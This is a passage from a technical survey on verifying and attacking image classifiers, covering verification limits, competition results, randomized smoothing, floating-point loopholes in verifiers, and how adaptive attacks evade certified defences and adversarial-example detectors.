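The last step is branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the problem into a case with x ≥ 0 and a case with x < 0. The ReLUs are linear in each case, so both give g = 0.5. With d inputs, every unsplit pair of ReLUs can lower the bound by ½, so the verifier has to split all of them and check 2ᵈ cases. For d = 10 that is 1,024 cases, far fewer than 10¹³, but each further input doubles the work. A complete verifier must continue until every case is settled, while an incomplete one stops earlier and returns no verdict.

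### The convex relaxation barrier

The proof would still fail between −1 and 1 with a better choice of lines. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU on that range is a triangle, which at x = 0 contains every output from 0 to ½. Because the relaxation doesn't capture that the two ReLUs always have the same output, it allows the first to be 0 while the second is ½, and the bound is again 0.

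*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method that relaxes each layer separately can give a tighter bound than the one from the tightest convex relaxation of every layer. For ReLU and most other common activation functions, methods based on the dual of the exact problem have exactly the same best bound, even though they start from the unrelaxed network.

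They then computed this best possible bound on small networks to see how much room for improvement was left. Computing it requires solving optimisation problems for every unit, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The results below are for handwritten digits (MNIST), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Robust error is the share of test images the network gets wrong under some permitted alteration.

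| | Trained on adversarial examples | Trained to be easy to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Robust error, lower limit from a standard attack | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Robust error according to a complete verifier | 16.3–34.4% | 14.5% |
| Upper limit, best layer-by-layer relaxation | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Upper limit, Wong and Kolter's fast relaxation | 71.3% | 18.3% |

For the first network, the best relaxation gives a bound about ten percentage points lower than the fast one's, but still far above the true value, which is at most 34.4%. Even with up to an hour per image, the complete verifier left about 18% of the images undecided. Hardness therefore limited verification in practice on a network with only 200 hidden units.

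The second network has the same architecture, and the verifier reached a definite answer for every image. This network's exact robust error is below the lower bound for the first network, and its ordinary accuracy is less than one percentage point lower. Designing for verification reduced accuracy more at larger budgets. With a budget of 0.3, the same training method produced a network that mislabelled 39% of unaltered digits.

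Loose bounds increase a detector's false positive rate because the detector rejects inputs as if the decision boundary were closer than it is. On MNIST networks trained without verification in mind, the certified distances to the boundary were 1.5 to 5 times shorter than the distances at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times shorter. Each comparison used ten images.

The barrier applies only to relaxing layers one at a time. Cutting-plane methods avoid it by adding inequalities that link several units. In the example, the single condition that both ReLUs have the same output would raise the bound from 0 to 0.5 without splitting. Branch and bound also avoids it, by making more units linear.

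α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, combines these techniques. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain what makes it fast. Earlier verifiers solved a separate linear program for each case. α,β-CROWN writes the conditions of each split into the bound calculation itself, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases together as one batch of matrix multiplications.

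### Results of the 2025 competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools, run on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, and the table gives its results on six of the benchmarks. A case counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

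| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Malware detection | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
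| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

In 2017, the original proofs about the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs could vary, but fewer than two thirds of the cases for much smaller residual networks with 3,072 inputs. The number of inputs alone does not determine the difficulty either, since the malware detectors have even more inputs and were easy to verify.

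On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN had up to 100 seconds per image. It proved robustness for 100 images, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 undecided. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and had already removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, so the share solved would be higher on ordinary test images. The networks are close in design to ResNet-18, a small, standard image classifier.

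Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear function. For the competition's transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team used networks with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and replaced one of the standard components. These networks correctly label only 60–62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

One benchmark contains 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using the same kind of encoding as the proof of NP-completeness. Half the formulas are satisfiable. Three tools solved all 100 cases, although a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Other tools solved between 10 and 59. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns how the work grows on the worst formulas, because the formulas tested were random and fairly small. But they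 show that even a network built to encode a logical puzzle may be easy for a good verifier and difficult for others.

The 2026 competition results were due in late July (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 figures may already understate what the best tools can do.

Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly with a certificate, is more useful to a defender than the share of cases a verifier solves. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had a certified accuracy of 33% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust network in *VanillaBench* keeps up to 64% accuracy under attack at the same budget. These are different networks from different years, so the gap has several causes. Attacks miss some adversarial examples, verifiers fail to certify some robust inputs, and training for certification can reduce accuracy.

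### Memory as a limit

On large networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers must hold all the weights and the coefficients of all the linear bounds on one graphics processor. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 GB, and computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs to a network with that layer took almost 27 GB.

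They adapted two techniques for training large models on several processors. One divides both the weights and the bound calculations. With two processors, each needed half the memory, but the technique had to use interval bounds for some intermediate layers. The final bounds were still valid but became much looser as networks got deeper. They matched the original bounds almost exactly for a shallow network, but were off by about 2.5 to 5.6 for a deeper one and by more than 700 for the deepest, which makes them useless there.

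The other technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide, fully connected networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks. It helps less in branch and bound, where complete verification most needs to save memory, because the adjustable slopes for individual units, not the weights, take up most of the memory there.

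### Randomized smoothing in place of a proof search

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for a proof. Its speed does not contradict the hardness results, because the method certifies the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input rather than the network itself, and only with high confidence.

Suppose the leading label wins a share p_A of the vote, the runner-up wins p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ. At an ℓ2 distance r, the leader's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The leader stays ahead until these two are equal, which gives the certified radius

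R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. The formula does not include the network's depth, activation functions or number of parameters, so any network that can label noisy images can have this kind of certificate.

Estimating the shares takes a lot of computation. Suppose the defender accepts a one-in-1,000 chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the defender can only claim a share of 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.35 for 2,000 and 1.9 for 100,000. Running the network on 100,000 copies instead of 2,000 therefore takes 50 times as much computation but raises the largest possible radius by only about 40%.

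The chance of error also matters more in deployment than in a laboratory, because an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, might obtain a false certificate after about 1,000 attempts. A defender can prevent this by generating the noise with a secret function of the input, so that repeated submissions give the same result, or by using more computation to make the chance of error much smaller.

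High dimension also limits the certificate, which covers changes up to a given ℓ2 length. Attackers often work within an ℓ∞ budget instead, which lets them change every pixel a little. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, and changing each by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of about 388ε. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.0016, less than half a step in an 8-bit image file. Covering the benchmark budget of 4/255 with the same vote would require a σ of about 4.7 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and noise that strong would obscure most of the picture.

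Smoothing therefore works best for small ℓ2 budgets. For example, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, and these images are far larger than those in the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

### Can a service check every answer?

Whether a service can check every answer depends on the method and on how long users can wait. A Lipschitz margin test adds almost no time to each answer, and interval bounds take a few times as long as running the network. Smoothing took 3.8 seconds per ImageNet picture in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Branch and bound may take the full 100 seconds on a CIFAR-100 picture, still much less than the core-hour per image that Marro and Lombardi's exact check took on smaller networks.

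A graphics processor that takes 100 seconds per picture can check 864 pictures a day. This could be acceptable for medical scans, if verifiers could handle networks of the necessary size. A car's camera at 30 frames per second would need 3,000 processors, and each result would still arrive 100 seconds after the frame, too late to be useful.

A service could try the faster methods first and use branch and bound only on the inputs they fail to certify. If time ran out, it would refuse to answer. The time limit would add false positives, because some of the refused inputs are robust. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the service would refuse all 71 undecided images and the 29 with counterexamples. An attacker could also slow the service for everyone else by sending inputs that always use up the full time limit, even if the service never accepted a wrong answer.

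The practical remedy for a service that needs quick answers is to choose a network for which quickly computed bounds are tight. Checking each answer then takes little time, but the network is harder to train and less accurate. The certified accuracies reached so far show that the loss of accuracy is often large.

### Proofs about a different program

Verifiers usually prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. In double precision, a computer that works from left to right evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

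Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited such errors against MIPVerify, the exact solver that Marro and Lombardi later used. They built small networks that had adversarial examples and asked MIPVerify to find one. In the simplest version, it wrongly reported in all 8,500 settings they tried that none existed, with each of three underlying solvers. They also added a backdoor to a digit classifier, and the verifier missed it completely. Adding very slight noise to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

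More careful verifiers account for their own rounding errors, so their bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds can still fail for the deployed network, because its own rounding can change its outputs. They tested eight verifiers, including a version of β-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently in different numerical environments. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier missed at least two of the hidden behaviours.

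In these experiments the attacker designs the network, as a dishonest supplier would. A defender who trains the network faces less risk, because rounding normally changes the scores only slightly, though it can still change the label when the top two scores are nearly equal. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition changed the label on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one part in a million. The number of results they counted as wrong rose from 7 to 58 when they allowed the tolerance, excluding one tool that relies on sampling and does not claim to give proofs.

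A defender could require a certified margin large enough to absorb any rounding error. For a single sum, standard error analysis gives a limit on this error that holds for every order of addition and is small when the weights are of ordinary size. The verifier would have to carry this allowance through every layer, which would loosen its bounds and cause more refusals.

Szász and colleagues recommend making the deployed program deterministic and having the verifier follow its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. This is awkward for busy services, which usually process requests in batches, because the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In one of their tests, a network running on the same software and graphics processor classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

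## Whether a certificate shows that the answer is right

Even a fast verifier with a proof that holds for the deployed program shows only that the network gives one label throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The label may still be wrong. Let x be the original input, x′ the input the defender receives, f the network, and y(·) the label a person would give. The defender wants to know that

f(x′) = f(x) = y(x) = y(x′).

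A certificate at the altered input x′ proves that the network gives x′ the same label as the original input x, provided that x lies within the certified radius. That label is correct for x′ if the network classifies x correctly and the alteration has not changed the true label. An attacker needs only one of these three things to be false.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the common description of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and if x′ is itself adversarial, that input may be the harmless original. They conclude that only a missing certificate gives the defender reliable information. This is slightly overstated, because by the symmetry argument a certificate also rules out every label-changing alteration smaller than its radius.

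Their example, a variant of the classifier that labels every picture a dog, gives one label 75% of the time whatever the input. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would therefore certify every image at a radius of about 0.34. Counting the radius as zero when the answer is wrong does not fully solve the problem. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a classifier with one constant label can exceed any chosen average radius, given enough noisy copies per image. With ten equally common labels, σ = 1 and a one-in-1,000 chance that a certificate is wrong, about 24 million copies per image give an average radius of 0.5, although 90% of the answers are wrong.

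### Changes larger than the certified radius

On the number line, an attack of size 0.4 passed a check of radius 0.2. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) tested whether this also happens with images when the altered picture must still look natural. They attacked smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, looking for wrong answers with large certificates. The less restricted version of their attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier did not abstain, and a stricter version succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radii.

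| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Altered images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the wrong answers had larger certified radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted inputs with larger radii would have favoured the altered ones.

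They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to have tight ℓ∞ bounds. At a certified radius of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images were certified with the wrong label, while 28–29% of unaltered images were certified with the right one. At a radius of 2/255, the attack's success rate is roughly 15% according to the paper's text, but the results table implies 46–50%.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that much smaller changes are enough. They tested three smoothing defences on ImageNet. For each setting, they used 100 images that the defence had labelled correctly and certified. Against an ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, their attack caused wrong answers on nearly all the images, compared with about 40% for the earlier attack. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label with a certificate,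 their attack succeeded on over 80% of images and the earlier one on just over 20%. The strongest defence, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, still failed on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of the change and the noise level.

In one of their examples, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of ℓ2 size 4 produced an image with a wrong label and a certified radius of 1.23. By the symmetry argument, the change has to be larger than the new radius. But a change can exceed that radius and still be small for an ImageNet picture. Spread evenly, a change of size 4 alters each value by less than three steps on the 8-bit scale.

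Vo and colleagues also asked people which of two altered pictures, one from each attack, looked more natural. People chose the picture from Vo and colleagues' attack 58–74% of the time. This comparison does not measure how often a person would notice that either picture had been altered.

### Rotations, colours and patches

Some changes look slight to a person but are large in any of the usual norms. Brightening an ImageNet picture by 5% of the full range moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 19. Changing every value in a 32 by 32 pixel square, which covers only 2% of the picture, by half the range moves it about 28. Certified radii from smoothing are around 1. Extending certificates to cover such distances would do harm, because Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple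 by a change of size 19, and a certificate that large could guarantee the same label for both pictures.

The remedy is therefore to certify a differently shaped set, not a larger ball. For patches of a known size, a defender can do this by voting. Suppose a classifier looks at a 32-pixel-wide picture through vertical strips four pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge, and labels each strip separately. A patch five pixels wide touches 8 of the 32 strips. At worst, it switches all eight votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 16. A vote of 25 to 7, a lead of 18, is therefore safe wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. Accuracy suffers because each vote uses only an eighth of the picture.

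This certificate also works for detection because another patch in the same place can undo a patch, so the defender can apply the test to the picture as received. Zhang and colleagues also describe CrossCert, a 2024 method that uses cross-checking to extend one-sided certified detection to patch attacks. A one-sided guarantee covers only one of a detector's two kinds of error.

A single angle determines a rotation, so the pictures an attacker can reach by rotating an image form a curve through pixel space. A verifier can divide the curve into short pieces, enclose each piece in a simple shape and bound the network's scores over that shape. But rotating a grid of pixels blends neighbouring values and pushes the corners out of the frame, so rotating the picture back does not quite restore the original. To detect rotations, a defender must therefore certify a somewhat larger set, which includes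 every picture that could have produced the one received.

An attacker can also combine methods, for example by rotating a picture and then adding faint noise. Separate certificates for rotations and for noise do not cover the combination, so the defender has to certify the two together.

### When the true label changes

A network can also err by keeping the same answer when the correct answer has changed. If an alteration turns an image of a 3 into a 5 and the network still answers 3, the answer is wrong, but the usual measure of robustness counts it as a success. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance and studied it on MNIST, the only image task on which networks had become robust to fairly large changes.

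They altered 100 test digits automatically, separately for each budget, and another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. This budget is very large, since a budget of 0.5 would allow every digit to be turned the same uniform grey.

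Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it matched people's labels on only 63% of those digits (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct given its assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label. People judged that some of these changes did alter it.

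Robust training made this problem worse. On the automatic alterations that changed which digit people saw at 0.4, an undefended network gave the same answer as people 51% of the time, while a defended network with 60% robust accuracy by the usual measure did so only 8% of the time. Even networks trained for budgets of about 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained with a large budget still did worse than the undefended one.

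A simplified version of their theoretical example shows why ordinary testing misses the fault. Suppose an input has two features. The true label is the sign of the first, which is always +½ or −½. The second is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in almost every example in the dataset. A network that uses only the second feature scores well on test data and has a certificate for any change smaller than 1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true label while the network's output stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, because it helps to predict the digit 8 but doesn't define it.

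For colour photographs, the usual budgets are probably too small for this to matter much yet. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the benchmark budget of 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures. Some defences already aim to resist changes of 32/255.

### Inputs unlike the training data

On the number line, an input of 50 is 49 away from the decision boundary and would get a very large certificate, even if all the training examples lay between 0 and 2. The same can happen in a ReLU network. Far from the training data, the network is linear, so its margin usually grows with distance, and so does the radius from a Lipschitz test.

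A defender can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, but attackers can fool these tests too. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) showed how to certify such a test. They trained classifiers on a familiar task and also on millions of unrelated images. For each unrelated image, they used interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence across an ℓ∞ ball around the image, and training lowered that bound. In one example, a classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes was given a picture of a chimpanzee. Changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 could not raise its confidence in any label above 22.7%, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty.

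The AUC here measures how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The guaranteed AUC below assumes that the attacker raises the confidence on each unfamiliar image to its proven limit.

| Familiar task | Unfamiliar images | Budget | AUC without attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 78.0% |
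| Digits (MNIST) | Letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

The guarantee is weaker the more the unfamiliar images look like the familiar ones. In the extreme case, letters, it ensures an AUC of only 3.3%. Attacks by Bitterwolf and colleagues brought the AUC down to 53.8%, so the true worst-case value lies between these two figures and is at best hardly better than guessing.

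The method reduces accuracy only slightly, unlike certifying robustness on familiar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network in the table labelled 90.1% of ordinary test images correctly, the same share as a normally trained network of the same design. Another method that also used interval bounds certified a network against changes of 2/255 to familiar images, and that network labelled 71.2% correctly.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, separated the two jobs. A small certified network estimates the probability p that an input is familiar, and any classifier, however large, supplies a probability q for each of K labels. The combined probability of a label is

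p·q + (1 − p)/K.

Since q is at most 1, the combined probability never exceeds p(K − 1)/K + 1/K. If K = 10 and no alteration within the budget can raise p above 0.2, confidence stays at or below 28% whatever the large classifier does, so nobody has to verify that classifier. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses smoothing to get a similar guarantee in the ℓ2 norm for any architecture, without further training.

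These guarantees show that if the detector flags an unfamiliar image, it will still flag that image after a small change. They do not show that it flags every unfamiliar image. Meinke and colleagues also leave out altered versions of familiar images, which are the usual adversarial examples. A defender could apply the symmetry argument to both tests at once by accepting an input only if every point within ε of it has the same label and counts as familiar. An accepted input could then not be a slightly changed version of one that the defender would have labelled differently or flagged. But these familiarity tests are trained to be robust only around unfamiliar images, so this check might reject a large share of ordinary inputs.

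### Who decides which inputs count as the same

Supporters of certification can reply that nobody promised protection outside the stated set. Zhang and colleagues, for example, have the defender announce the budget in advance. Critics accept the mathematics, and Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both say that the certificates in their experiments remained valid. Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, and they call for research on how people understand such claims. They also point out that the significance of a radius depends on the dataset, since a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other pictures in one dataset and none in another.

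The reply is fair, but the defender must still choose the set. Goodfellow and Papernot had already called small norm balls somewhat arbitrary. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned, in their sense, if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its true label than to any input with a different one. Anyone with such a distance could classify every input correctly by storing one example of each label and comparing new inputs with those examples, so a defender who had one would not need a certificate. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, equal to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

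A certificate's set may leave out many inputs that people would judge the same as the original, as long as it contains none that they would judge different. Small norm balls, slight rotations, and small patches that do not cover the object mostly meet this condition. Adding such sets to the certificate blocks particular attacks, but it requires more computation and leads to more refusals. It cannot block every attack, because an attacker may use any change that people overlook, including kinds that nobody has thought to list. No single radius suits every input, because a change that is harmless in a picture of a large object may erase a small one.

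Even a perfect set would not prove that the network's answer f(x) equals the right answer y(x). A defender can use test data to estimate how often the network gives certified wrong answers on ordinary inputs. But if the rate is 2%, an attacker can look for a photograph in that 2% and submit it unaltered.

The difficulty is smaller where something other than human perception limits the attacker. The collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition take five measured quantities as input, such as distances and angles. Engineers can state how large the measurement errors may be and, for some situations, which manoeuvres would be wrong. In those situations, a proof over that range covers both the permitted inputs and the correctness of the answer. Nobody can fully specify the permitted inputs or the correct answers for photographs.

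## Whether the statistical signs survive an informed attacker

Since nobody can fully specify which photographs are permitted or what the right answers are, many defenders rely on statistical signs of tampering, such as a lack of similar training examples or an unusually close decision boundary. The experiments that introduced these signs mostly used attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a photograph that the classifier gets wrong but that doesn't show the sign.

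### What an adaptive evaluation must show

A detection rate is measured only on the altered inputs that one attack program produced. Feinman and colleagues' dropout test, for instance, worked against an attack that stopped at the decision boundary but not against one that continued past it. The rate for either attack is weak evidence about the rest of the ball of radius ε, where a different attacker may find an input that evades detection.

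Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers: one who does not know there is a detector, one who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. They argue that a defender must show that even the third attacker fails, and must report how many attacks the detector catches at a stated false positive rate, preferably 1%. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST.

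When an informed attack fails, the attack itself may be at fault. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout test left 60% of the altered images detected. They found that the detector's score had made their search work badly, and a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several signs of a faulty search:

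- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
- an attacker who cannot see the network does better than one who can;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker;
- an attacker with no budget limit still fails on some inputs.

The last sign is conclusive because an attacker who can change an image without limit could replace it with an ordinary picture of something else. An evaluation that shows none of these signs still covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

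### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The table shows how much, on average, an attacker had to change an image to succeed against four of the detectors. The experiments did not measure how many images withstood attack when the size of the change was limited.

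| Detector | Dataset | Attacks caught, attacker unaware | Mean ℓ2 change, no detector | Mean ℓ2 change, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for altered images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout test | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
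| Dropout test | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout test was the hardest to evade, since it made the attacker change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much. But an L2 change of 1.1, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by only about 5/255, within the usual limit of 8/255, and Carlini and Wagner describe the altered images as indistinguishable from the originals.

To evade Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector on MNIST, an attacker had to change images by an average of 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it. Images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack had a higher density than the originals 80% of the time, whereas Feinman and colleagues had usually seen density fall.

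Some apparent signs of tampering came from the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that altered MNIST digits differ from ordinary ones in the directions in which ordinary digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' black borders, which attacks usually brighten slightly. An attacker can remove this sign by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference even when the attacker did nothing to hide one.

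Another detector, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, tests hidden layers in stages. They reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the first stage caught 62% with 37% false positives. All the stages together flagged 92% of unaltered digits, which is too many for the detector to be useful. The datasets differ, so the ImageNet and MNIST results are not strictly comparable.

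### Local dimensionality and nearest neighbours

The same thing happened to later detectors. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without formal guarantees that one conference accepted in 2018. Seven seemed robust because they deprived attacks of useful gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

The nine included Ma and colleagues' measure of local intrinsic dimensionality, which had reached AUCs of 82–99.8% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The detector passed 97% of their altered images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The accuracy and AUC figures are not directly comparable, but such similar pass rates give the defender almost no information.

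Papernot and McDaniel had tested their Deep k-Nearest Neighbours against an informed attacker, and the attacker mostly failed. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST and compared that attack with a stronger one. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9% under the original attack and 17.4% under the new one. The original attack tried to make the altered digit resemble one particular training image at the first layer, but the attacker only needs most of the neighbours to have the wrong label.

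Papernot and McDaniel had expected low credibility to expose such inputs. At this budget, altered digits did have low credibility, averaging 0.10 compared with 0.66 for unaltered ones. But under an ℓ2-limited version of the attack, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the average credibility of altered digits rose to 0.38. A credibility threshold of 0.38 could reject up to about 38% of unaltered digits. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility cannot catch their attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

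Also in 2019, Hosseini and two colleagues evaded Roth and colleagues' detector, which examined how random noise shifts a network's scores. They altered pictures so that the scores resembled those of ordinary pictures.

### Why a second test may cost the attacker little

A detector computes its score from the input, just as the network computes its label, so the two together form one larger classifier with "refuse" as an additional label. An attacker who can search for inputs that fool the network can run the same kind of search against this larger classifier, looking for an input that is misclassified and not refused.

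A simplified calculation shows how little avoiding detection may add to the change an attacker has to make. Suppose the network's decision and the detector's score both change linearly with the input, and the shortest way across the decision boundary also raises the score. To avoid detection, the attacker has to cross the boundary in a direction that leaves the score unchanged. If θ is the angle between the direction that changes the decision fastest and the one that raises the score fastest, the change must be 1/sin θ times as large as the shortest one. At 65° that adds 10%, about as much as the extra label did on MNIST. The angle would have to be less than 12° for the change to be five times as large. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a score that has little to do with the network's decision hardly hinders the attacker.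 Real networks are not linear, but the calculation explains why a defender should look for a score that the attacker cannot hold steady while changing the label.

Some defenders have therefore combined tests that seem to place conflicting demands on an attacker. In 2019 Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that adds random noise to each picture and also counts the steps a new attack needs to change its label. An altered picture just past the boundary between labels tends to fail the noise test, while one deeper in the region of the wrong label needs more steps than an ordinary picture. The detector would be safe if no altered picture could pass both tests, but Tramèr and three colleagues re-examined 13 defences in 2020, including this one, and found altered pictures that did.

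Such requirements provably conflict when classes are well separated and densely sampled, or when a trusted source signs each input. Both results depend on assumptions about the data or the source that a statistical test on ordinary photographs cannot guarantee.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing new signs. *GradID* (2025) returns to intrinsic dimension but measures it on gradients with respect to the network's weights. Ma and colleagues had found higher local dimensionality around altered inputs, whereas *GradID* hypothesizes that the gradients of altered inputs occupy fewer dimensions than those of natural ones.

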